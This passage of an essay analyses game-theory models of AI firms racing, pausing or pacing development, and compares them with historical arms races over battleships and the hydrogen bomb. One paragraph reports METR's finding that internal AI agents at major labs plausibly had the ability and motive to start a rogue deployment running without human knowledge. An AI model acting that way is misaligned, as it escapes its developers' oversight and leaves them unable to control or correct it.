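The drawback of relying on talk is that normal governments sometimes trust the wrong rival. In the example, a normal government has a 15% chance of meeting a very tough one, which calls itself a dove and then arms. Baliga and Sjöström show that any arrangement where talk prevents an otherwise certain race must involve some betrayal of this kind. They describe Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain as an insincere dovish strategy.

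In this model, the most aggressive players make the same peaceful statement as those who mean it, so an AI company's endorsement of a slower pace wouldn't show whether the company meant it. The statement could still help, because a company that believes most of its rivals are sincere may risk slowing down.

Talk can fail even when almost everyone is sincere, because there is always an equilibrium in which each side ignores what the other says and arms. Talk is also useless if a side gains a lot by arming when the other does not, because the game is then a prisoner's dilemma.

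### Two firms heading for the same disaster

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, arming has a cost but doesn't risk a shared disaster. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds that risk. In its model, two firms develop a technology at the same constant speed. Either can stop at any time but can't restart. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's improves.

As long as either firm is still advancing the most capable technology, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built. In effect, disaster lies at some unknown level of technology that only the leader can reach, so a second racer adds no danger and premise 4 holds exactly.

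Early in the race, another step may bring more profit than danger, and each firm continues regardless of what the other does. Later, the danger outweighs the profit, and each firm would rather stop if the other does too. If both firms are known to be willing to stop, and each sees immediately when the other has stopped, the race always ends by that point. A firm left racing alone would want to stop, so each firm knows that if it stops, the other will too. Competition still takes them at least as far as a firm would go if its rival had never developed anything.

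Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag before a firm detects that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops falls behind at once, and the danger continues until its rival notices. If the lag is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may race until disaster strikes, even though each is willing to stop and knows that the other is too. If the lag is short enough, willing firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second. They therefore race past the point where they should have stopped, though less far when detection is faster.

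The model's last assumption is that a firm's rival may be a type that never stops, which Fudenberg and Koh call "crazy." Each firm knows whether it is willing to stop, but knows only the probability that its rival is.

### How much trust it takes to stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, disaster arrives at rate λ = 1 and firms discount future profits at rate r = 0.1. A firm's profits grow at rate α = 0.5 as its own technology advances and shrink at rate β = 0.25 as its rival's does. If the unit of time is a year, continuing for a year carries a roughly 63% chance of disaster. A year of progress raises a firm's profits by about 65%, and a year of progress by its rival lowers them by about 22%. These numbers illustrate the model and aren't estimates for AI.

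The detection rate, ω, is one divided by the average time a firm takes to learn that its rival has stopped, so ω = 0.5 means an average of two years. At that rate, the possible outcomes have the following values, in years of a firm's current profits.

| What happens | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/r | 10 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm races on until it notices | (r + ω) / [r(ω + r + λ − α)] | 5.45 |
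| The firm stops now, and a willing rival races on until it notices | (r + ω) / [r(ω + r + λ + β)] | 3.24 |
| Both race until disaster | 1 / (r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| The firm stops, and the rival never does | 1 / (r + λ + β) | 0.74 |

If a rival is certain never to stop, a firm gets 1.18 by racing and 0.74 by stopping, so racing is the best reply, consistent with the argument for following. But racing gains the firm only 0.44 over stopping, because disaster will probably end the race soon whatever the firm does. If both firms stopped now, the outcome would be worth almost nine years of profits more than racing to the end.

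With instant detection, a firm that stops gets 10 if its rival is willing to stop and 0.74 if it isn't. Compared with racing until disaster, stopping gains the firm 8.82 in the first case and loses it 0.44 in the second. Stopping is therefore worthwhile if the odds that the rival is willing are at least 0.44/8.82, which is a probability near 5%. Even a firm that is 90% sure its rival will never stop does better by stopping. Below the threshold, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.

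When detection takes two years on average, willing firms can both stop on the same date, each expecting the other to do so, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Stopping together takes less trust. A firm that keeps racing to check that its rival has stopped gets 5.45 instead of 10 if the rival was willing to stop, and is better off by 0.44 if it wasn't. The firm therefore needs odds of at least 0.096 that its rival is willing in order to stop on the agreed date. Stopping first against a rival that will race until it notices brings 3.24 at best, so it takes odds of at least 0.21.

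These two thresholds create three zones of trust, where trust means each firm's belief that the other is willing to stop.

| Trust | Odds that the rival is willing | Probability | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 0.096 | Below 8.7% | Both race until disaster |
| Medium | 0.096 to 0.21 | 8.7% to 17.4% | Willing firms may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
| High | Above 0.21 | Above 17.4% | Willing firms may stop at once, and are unlikely to race until disaster |

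In the high zone, the chance that two willing firms never stop is at most the square of 0.21 divided by the odds, or about 4% at even odds. In the medium zone, whether they stop depends largely on what they expect of each other. Two willing firms, each with a 15% chance of facing a willing rival, could both stop today, but if each expects the other to race until it sees a stop, neither will stop first.

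In this example, Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause would rule out any restraint only if each side were more than 91% sure that the other would never stop. But if a firm's rival really never stops, trust doesn't protect the firm, because the disaster comes whatever the firm does.

### Why faster detection can hurt before it helps

Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also makes cheating on an agreement to stop together more attractive. A firm that races past the agreed date quickly learns whether its rival kept the agreement, so it runs less risk of disaster while it waits.

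The figures below come from applying Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to different lags. In each row, both firms race until disaster if the probability that a rival is willing to stop is below the first figure. If that probability is above the second figure, stopping first is worthwhile, even against a rival that will keep racing until it notices that the other firm has stopped.

| Average time to detect a stop | Racing is unavoidable below | Stopping first pays above |
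|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 15 months | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Instant | 4.7% | 4.7% |

As the detection lag falls from four years to 15 months, firms need more trust to stop together, so the range in which racing is unavoidable grows. Below 15 months, stopping first becomes easier than stopping together, and that range shrinks again.

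Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that put the odds of a rival being willing to stop at 0.09, a probability of about 8%. If a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to detect, willing firms can stop together. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it takes less than about seven months, a firm is willing to stop first. Governments that shortened the detection time only enough to reach the middle range could therefore lose an agreement that slower monitoring had allowed. This happens only when trust is fairly low. At even odds, willing firms can stop at every lag in the table.

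The harm from partial improvement also depends on what firms can do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and later resume, and a longer lag always makes restraint harder to sustain.

### When the result holds

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a tiny chance that a rival is aggressive can destroy restraint, but in *Racing to Ruin* restraint can survive even when the rival is probably determined to race. The models differ in how much protection racing gives. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a government with an average arming cost of 5 avoids a loss of 12 by arming against an armed rival, so it holds back only if it thinks its rival is at least 59% likely to do the same. A firm in *Racing to Ruin* gains little by keeping up with a rival that never stops, because disaster will probably destroy both.

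The first model better fits the views of people who think the technology is fairly safe but expect a rival's victory to mean permanent subjugation, while the second better fits the views of people who expect the technology to kill everyone.

Fudenberg and Koh's thresholds hold only when the danger of another step (λ) outweighs the gain from it (α). The required trust rises quickly as the gap between them narrows. If λ is 0.6 instead of 1, with an average lag of two years, racing is unavoidable unless a rival is at least 38% likely to be willing to stop. If λ falls below α, a firm prefers to continue even after its rival has stopped, so trust no longer helps.

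As in the earlier models, if a second racer adds enough danger, a firm does best to stop even when its rival never will. With the numbers used here, this is true when the rate of disaster with both firms racing is above 1.5, given a rate of 1 with only one racing.

Both firms in the model also know the risk and agree on it. In practice, a developer that thinks the danger is small will have sensible reasons to keep going, and its rivals won't be able to tell it apart from one that would never stop. But evidence that the danger is greater than it thought could make it willing to stop, which the model doesn't allow.

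The disaster in *Racing to Ruin* comes from developing new technology, not from having it. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains after development stops. Stopping doesn't remove the risk that already exists, so the decision to stop depends on how fast the risk is growing, not how high it is. If the danger is severe but no longer rising, firms have no reason to stop, and a higher background risk makes them race for longer because they have less future to protect.

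Fudenberg and Koh's willing firms are also all alike. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fear spreads through governments that are each slightly less aggressive than the last. *Racing to Ruin* has no such intermediate types, and including them might make a race harder to avoid than the thresholds imply. A smaller problem is that the numerical example breaks the paper's stated condition that r be greater than α − β. The values in the tables don't depend on that condition, because disaster is likely enough that the payoffs from racing stay finite.

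The model has only two firms. With more, the danger would remain for all of them if even one never stopped. Suppose a developer has nine rivals and thinks each is 75% likely to be willing to stop, independently of the others. The chance that all nine are willing is about 7.5%. The two-firm thresholds don't apply exactly to larger groups, but a developer could think each rival is likely to be willing to stop and still expect at least one to keep going.

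## When the leader can slow down and the others follow

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can never start again, but a real AI company that slows down can speed up later. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and find that a leader can sometimes slow down alone, let its rival catch up, and then both can keep a safe pace. This works if the danger is large compared with the profit from speed and the rival is willing to hold back once it has caught up. If the rival will race regardless, the leader usually does better to keep racing too, unless the danger is very high.

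### A race against a moving safety threshold

Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and either can change its speed at any time. A firm's capability is its total development so far. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. If g = 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability.

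There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk grows the further the leader is above the threshold. A follower adds no danger as long as it stays behind. Pausing is less effective here than in *Racing to Ruin*, because a leader that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up.

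In this model, pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g. The AI industry was already using the word. The employees who petitioned for a slowdown in July 2026 called their statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing capability growth so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", and said this did not mean halting training.

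As in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. With α = 2 and β = 1, each firm's profits grow at a rate of 1 when the two stay level.

### Three levels of risk

The danger grows as racers move away from the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as a single number, the effective risk. This is the constant rate of disaster that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value as the real, rising risk does. Two cutoffs then divide the possible cases.

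| Effective risk | If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | Which strategies are stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth two firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. Racing raises each firm's rate of capability gain by 1 − g, and each unit that both gain is worth α − β to each firm. If the danger costs less than the cutoff, lasting restraint is impossible. This is because a firm at the threshold can race and secure at least the value of a joint race, which is more than pacing would bring, whatever its rival does.

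The upper cutoff is the extra growth a firm gets by racing when its rival's course is fixed. The rival does the same damage whether or not the firm races, so this cutoff doesn't depend on β. Below the cutoff, racing is the best reply to a rival that always races. Above it, a leader at the threshold gains by pacing for a while, even if its rival never slows down, because a period without danger is worth more than the ground it loses.

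"Pacing only" means that racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium, as Fudenberg and Koh prove, but it doesn't guarantee that two firms will pace. Only a firm that is ahead can reduce the danger by slowing down. When the firms are level and one of them races, the racer determines the danger, so the other loses profits by holding back without making anyone safer. In a version of the model with hidden progress, two firms that start level can both keep racing however high the risk is.

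When the risk is between the cutoffs, the firms are in a stag hunt, with joint pacing as the better outcome. They can sustain joint pacing with the threat that both will race forever once either departs from the agreed speed. They can make this threat because a firm that has slowed down can speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the threat works for a wide range of profit functions whenever pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together and the risk never rises above the upper cutoff.

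A visible commitment might slow a technology race as well as speed one up. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all the firms may end up better off.

### What a leader gives up

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective risk of 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The leader's capability is 0.2, exactly at the threshold, and the follower's is 0.1. The values below are the leader's total future profits, adjusted for the risk of disaster and discounted at a rate of 3. A value of 1 equals the leader's current profits over one unit of time. The last value comes from applying the paper's formula to the same case.

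| The leader | The follower | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Always races | 0.3448 |
| Paces until the follower catches up, then races | Always races | 0.3396 |
| Paces throughout | Races until level, then paces | 0.3699 |

The follower needs 0.2 units of time to close the gap. During that time the leader's profits stay flat, because the follower's progress cancels the benefit of the leader's own. If the leader had raced, its profits would have been 22% higher by the end of that period, but it would have run about a 6% risk of disaster.

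If the leader slows down against a rival that always races, it gives up its lead for a short period of safety and then enters the same race with no advantage. This is worth about 1.5% less than racing from the start. If the rival is disposed to pace, the leader gives up the same lead, but the danger never returns, and slowing down is worth about 7% more than racing.

On these figures, a leader that is unsure which kind of rival it has does better on average by slowing down if there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will pace after drawing level. This threshold is an inference from the payoffs, since both firms in the model know each other's strategy. It is low because the leader loses little by slowing down mistakenly if it can see at once that its rival is still racing and respond.

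A follower can race to catch up without breaking the arrangement. Its progress adds no danger while it is behind, and it lets both start to pace their progress together sooner. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a follower that slowed down too early would make the leader less willing to wait for it.

### How much slack a leader has

In this model, a longer lead can make slowing down less attractive, even though the leader could slow down for longer without losing first place. The leader has to wait longer for its rival to draw level, and it earns less in the meantime than it would by racing. In the example, pacing at once is better than racing forever only if the lead is shorter than about 0.29, which is nearly three times the lead in the table. But if the effective risk is above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold is willing to pace however long its lead is.

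Distance from the threshold also matters. A leader below it can race up to it without danger, but one that has passed it must wait for safety to catch up, and the further past it is, the longer it remains exposed. In the same example, the paper's formulas imply that two level firms prefer pausing together to racing together only while they are less than about 0.65 above the threshold. Beyond that point, they race on because waiting offers so little protection. A pause starting at 0.65 would last 1.3 units of time, with about a 93% chance of disaster before safety caught up.

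Severe danger can therefore encourage restraint early on but prevent it later. Even a leader that intends to stop may first race a little further, because close to the threshold the added danger can be small, while the extra profit begins immediately.

Faster safety progress favours pacing. It reduces the danger of racing, because racers don't get as far above the threshold, but it reduces the profit advantage of racing by more. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs in the example from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. An effective risk just above 0.2 then rules out perpetual racing, whereas at g = 0.5 it would rule out lasting restraint. Still, if the danger rises slowly enough with distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

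Patience also helps when the danger grows with distance above the threshold, because the worst risks of a race come late and a patient firm gives them more weight. If the danger is the same at every distance, patience doesn't move the boundaries between the three regions.

However, cooperation between firms isn't always safe. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when a firm's profits grow fast enough to outweigh both discounting and the risk of disaster, two firms can earn more by taking turns racing than by pacing. Both accept some danger of disaster for the sake of profit.

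### Hidden models

So far, each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and deploy them after a fixed lag. Rivals learn about a model only when its developer deploys it, which is also when the model starts to bring profits or danger.

A firm that secretly races builds a lead before its rival finds out. Even if the rival then starts racing immediately, the cheating firm keeps its lead as long as both move at the same speed. A longer detection lag increases the benefit of cheating because it gives the firm more time to build that lead.

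The lag matters only when the effective risk is between the two cutoffs, where firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. Below the lower cutoff pacing is impossible, and above the upper one firms can sustain it at any lag. The limits below come from the paper's formulas, using the same numbers as before and assuming that the danger is the same at every distance above the threshold.

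| Risk above the threshold | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Transparency is therefore most valuable when the danger is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could gain by committing to reveal its internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation with continuous access to the firm's work. The evaluator shortens the lag only if rivals learn what it finds.

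The evaluator METR has already gained some of this access. Its *Frontier Risk Report* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026) says METR staff examined the companies' most capable internal models. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies were worried about unreleased models.

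These reports conflict with the assumption that an AI model creates danger only after deployment. If hidden models are dangerous at once but earn money only later, secret racing should be less attractive to a firm that understands the risk. This is an inference, and correcting another simplification in the analysis might make secret racing more attractive.

A hidden model can also benefit its developer before it brings in any sales. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that the Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He said it had raised productivity so much that the team brought some of its plans forward by six months. If a secret model speeds up work on the next one, a firm that cheats gains more during the lag than the theoretical model includes, so pacing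 probably requires a shorter lag than the table suggests.

Amodei has suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes also requiring the company to make the model available to the public for at least 90 days before using it in this way. In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, this would let rivals see a new AI model before it could add to its developer's speed. The public would also get the model sooner, which is a drawback if the model is unsafe.

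### If the assumptions fail

The proofs in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cover only two firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh say that one of their results extends to larger groups: if every firm is willing to stop and sees each stop immediately, they all stop by a certain point. A leader that slows down with several followers also needs all of them to hold back after they catch up. With the same payoffs as in the example and two independent followers, each would have to be at least 41% likely to pace, compared with 17% for a single follower. More firms should therefore make restraint harder, though nobody has proved this for the pacing model.

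Both firms also know how the danger rises and where the threshold is. Suppose instead that the leader puts the effective risk at 0.9 and the follower puts it at 0.4. The follower's estimate is below the lower cutoff, so it will keep racing after it catches up, and the leader will have given up its lead for a temporary slowdown. Disagreement should therefore favour racing, because the firm that sees the least danger can determine how fast both go. A leader with good evidence of danger would have a selfish reason to share it, since doing so might persuade its rival to pace. These are inferences too, and they assume that firms can measure safety and capability on the same scale, which nobody yet knows how to do.

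In the model, safety progress doesn't depend on what the firms build, but Amodei argues that it does. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the AI models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, whereas current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If safety research needs more capable models to study, a complete pause could slow it down and leave a firm above the threshold for longer. Pacing would slow the research less, since capability would keep growing. A firm could also move staff from capability work to safety while it slows down. If that raised g, the proved result about faster safety progress suggests that restraint would become easier.

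AI that speeds up AI research could have the opposite effect. Amodei says that progress has been much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. If this doubled the firms' top speed but left safety research at its old pace, the cutoffs in the example would rise from 0.5 and 1 to 1.5 and 3. A constant risk of 0.9, which had been enough to support pacing, would no longer be enough, and the firms would race. If the same AI also doubled the speed of safety research, the cutoffs would rise to 1 and 2, still too high for a risk of 0.9 to support pacing.

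Finally, the firms count a disaster only as a loss of their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, and some firms may. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, although this is a chief executive's account of his own company.

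But concerns beyond profit can also favour racing. In the same essay, Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. In the model, a leader that lets its rival catch up loses only some profit. A government that thought its rival would use an equal position to prepare for domination would expect to lose much more, and might refuse to give up its lead even where two companies would both slow down. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but they have proved them only for firms that maximise profits.

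## Arms races that drew rivals in, and races against rivals who were not racing

Governments have more to fear from a rival than lost profits, and in several arms races of the twentieth century they sped up because they believed a rival was doing so. Britain and Germany were both building battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union were both building hydrogen bombs after the Second. But the United States also rushed to build the first atomic bomb, and later a large force of long-range missiles, against rivals that had decided not to race.

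### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained why states find it hard to escape the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another. Householders can put bars on their windows without alarming their neighbours, but a navy large enough to protect a country's shipping can also raid its neighbours' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the country intends.

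According to Jervis, the dilemma arises mainly from the harm a state would suffer if an armed rival caught it unarmed. A state that would be destroyed has to arm at the first sign of danger, while one that would survive can wait to see what its rival does before responding. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself because the sea gave it time, but Austria could not because it had strong powers all around it.

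Leaders who don't notice the dilemma make it worse. They know their own weapons are defensive, assume their rivals know it too, and treat any objection as proof of bad intentions. They may also fail to consider mutual restraint. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and favoured building without mentioning the possibility that neither would build.

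The opposite mistake, treating an aggressive rival as a frightened one, can do just as much harm. Many British leaders in the 1930s believed that mutual fear had caused the First World War, so they treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances. A government can understand the security dilemma and still misjudge whether its rival is frightened or aggressive.

### Battleships, 1906 to 1914

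In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and more heavily armed than earlier battleships that it made them largely obsolete. Britain's huge lead in older ships then mattered less, and Germany could compete on more equal terms.

Germany had already committed itself to a large fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz's navy laws of 1898 and 1900 fixed the number of battleships and a timetable for replacing them, so that parliament could not easily cut the programme from year to year. This commitment was much like Schelling's example of an executive bound by law, because it was public and could be changed only by another law.

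Britain's determination came from its geography. The Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that if the German fleet became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own fleet could seize Germany's colonies and trade in any quarrel.

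Britain's new Liberal government first tried slowing down, cutting yearly orders for battleships and battlecruisers from four to three, and then to two in 1908. Germany amended its navy law that year and raised its own yearly orders to four. These figures exclude three ships that Australia, New Zealand and the Malay states paid for.

| Programme year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 2 | 4 |
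| 1909 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912 | 4 | 2 |
| 1913 | 5 | 3 |

The jump to eight ships followed a public scare. The Admiralty feared that German shipyards were secretly working ahead of the published timetable. Winston Churchill, who had argued in the cabinet for fewer ships, later wrote that the secret ships had never existed. Germany was a real rival, but Britain had overestimated how fast it was building.

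In February 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a settlement. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany became involved in a European war. Britain would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany, and Germany would not give up its plans to expand its fleet further in return for that. The talks failed because the two governments could not agree on the number of ships without also agreeing on who would fight beside whom.

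The following month Churchill, now in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would keep 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany and would build two ships for every one that Germany added to its existing programme. He also offered a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start building a new ship. Britain was therefore willing to slow down if Germany did, although it threatened to outbuild Germany at any pace Germany chose.

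Germany did slow down. The 1908 law had already scheduled a drop to two ships a year from 1912, and an amendment passed in 1912 restored only part of the difference. In 1913 the government turned to its army, enlarging it by more than 100,000 men, because Russia was rebuilding its forces and the Balkan Wars had weakened Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Germany could not afford both an army that could fight France and Russia and a navy that could challenge Britain.

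Britain therefore outlasted Germany, much as patent-race models predict when a follower can see that it won't catch up. But Britain's resolve was only one cause. Britain had no land border with a great power and could put its money into ships, while Germany had a more urgent contest on land. A challenger without that contest might have kept going longer.

Britain won the race but still didn't feel secure. It moved warships home from distant seas and worked more closely with France, which tied it more firmly to one side in Europe. Churchill also worried that an enemy might acquire the battleships that small countries were buying. In a passage that Jervis quotes, he wrote of those countries, "It is sport to them. It is death to us." Britain and Germany were at war by August 1914.

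### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, and adding more fuel can make the explosion almost as large as the designer wants. American scientists had been studying the idea for seven years when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, then asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an "all-out" effort to build a hydrogen bomb.

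The advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the wartime atomic bomb laboratory or held other leading scientific posts. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of success within five years at better than even, but all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the weapon. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally because they thought the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage. Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* records that when a lawyer asked Oppenheimer in 1954 whether the majority had opposed only a crash programme, he replied that it had opposed the programme itself.

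The six also wrote that an American hydrogen bomb programme would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own bomb, and that if the Soviet Union ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to ask other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. None of the eight proposed disarmament, and the same report recommended more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use and a study of how to produce more nuclear material.

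The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Truman made his decision in a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950. Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. He took the Soviet Union's ability to build the bomb as settling that it would.

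The tests took place in the following order, with dates and yields from York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) and Wellerstein and Geist's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2017). A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons.

| Date | Country | Yield | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | 10 megatons | "Mike", the first true hydrogen bomb, far too heavy to use as a weapon |
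| November 1952 | United States | 500 kilotons | "King", a very large atomic bomb with no fusion stage |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | 400 kilotons | A bomb that an aircraft could carry, with about a fifth of its energy from fusion |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | 15 megatons | "Bravo", a hydrogen bomb in a form aircraft could deliver |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 megatons | The first Soviet bomb on the same principle as Mike |

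### Could the United States have waited?

Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories, worked out what might have happened if Truman had followed his advisers. York assumed that the Soviet Union would have continued its own programme despite American restraint. The United States would have kept improving its atomic bombs and started a crash programme only after detecting the partly thermonuclear Soviet test of August 1953.

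In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The United States would have tested one between September 1955 and April 1956, at most about five months later. York considered this gap small because countries typically need several years after a first test to build a large number of usable weapons, and the United States had more production capacity. In his most probable case, the Soviet test would have come after the American one, in 1957 or 1958, because Soviet scientists could not have learned from the Mike test that a much better design existed.

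The American stockpile also made waiting safer. Wellerstein (2012) notes in *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* that in 1955 the United States had 3,057 atomic bombs to the Soviet Union's 200, and also had long-range bombers and bases close to Soviet territory. Jervis thinks a state in this position can tolerate its rival moving first. He uses the H-bomb debate as an example, and quotes the opposing view that letting the Soviet Union get the bomb first would make catastrophe "all but certain".

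York's timetable assumes that American scientists would have found the right design just as quickly after a later start. Wellerstein questions this because Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam made the key discovery in 1951, during the crash programme. The physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952 that the discovery had been largely accidental. If so, nobody can say with confidence when either country would have made it, and York's dates could be too early or too late.

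York's most probable case also depends on how much Soviet scientists learned from American tests. A 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that fallout from those tests gave other countries information essential for copying the bomb. But according to Wellerstein, Soviet scientists later said they had bungled their analysis of fallout from the Mike test. Wellerstein and Geist, working from Soviet documents, think the 1953 Soviet bomb was an important step toward the 1955 design. That makes a long Soviet delay less likely, but it doesn't affect York's worst case, which assumes no delay.

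### What Stalin would have done

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist most responsible for the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later a dissident, thought Truman's advisers had misjudged their rival. *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) quotes a 1989 passage in which Sakharov wrote that Stalin and his circle already understood the weapon's potential and would not have given it up. In his view, they would have seen American restraint either as a trick, and refused to fall for it, or as a sign of "stupidity or weakness", and exploited it.

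The dates support Sakharov. York believed both countries had begun high-priority programmes between late 1949 and early 1950, but Soviet documents that came out after York's article suggest the Soviet programme started earlier. In April 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed report on American research, and Gorelik says this led Stalin to step up the work. That June, a second group of physicists, including Sakharov, joined one that had been studying the bomb since 1946. The historian David Holloway's *Research note* adds that Soviet writers don't mention Truman's 1950 decision as a reason for the Soviet programme, although it also finds that the two countries influenced each other's decisions about weapons.

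Ordinary American research, which a spy had revealed, was enough to make the Soviet Union act before the United States accelerated. Soviet researchers also reasoned much as their American counterparts did. Sakharov recalled "the inner certainty that this work was indispensable" in a passage on the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*.

Sakharov was a scientist judging in hindsight, and he never took part in Stalin's decisions. But Bundy found that neither Oppenheimer nor his colleague James Conant ever gave a solid reason to hope that American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint. On this evidence, the Soviet Union under Stalin was about as close as any government in these four cases to a rival that would never stop.

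Sakharov's argument supports premise 1, that the rival would not turn back. York can accept all of it, because he assumed from the start that the Soviet programme would continue. He argues that the United States could still have waited several years without losing much, because it was strong enough to survive coming second for a short time. A committed rival therefore gives an actor a reason to follow only if the actor can't safely follow late.

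Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought no president could have acted on it. If Truman had held back and the Soviet Union had then appeared to break through, the political damage at home would have been severe. Bundy complained that nobody showed Truman a third choice. The Fermi and Rabi proposal could have become a ban on large thermonuclear tests, which each country could have monitored from outside the other's territory while continuing its theoretical work. No American official ever asked Stalin to agree to such a ban, though Bundy admitted that he might well have refused.

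Secrecy helped narrow the choice. Truman kept the question from the public and decided before a debate could begin. George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, advised on the decision without knowing how many atomic bombs the United States had, so he could not judge whether it was safe to wait.

Some opponents of the hydrogen bomb also feared that an American effort would spur the Soviet one. Bethe warned in 1952 that by publicly stepping up the programme, "we shall force the Russians even more into developing this weapon". Teller replied that the Soviet Union might already be far ahead. Both programmes continued until they succeeded.

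### The race against a German bomb

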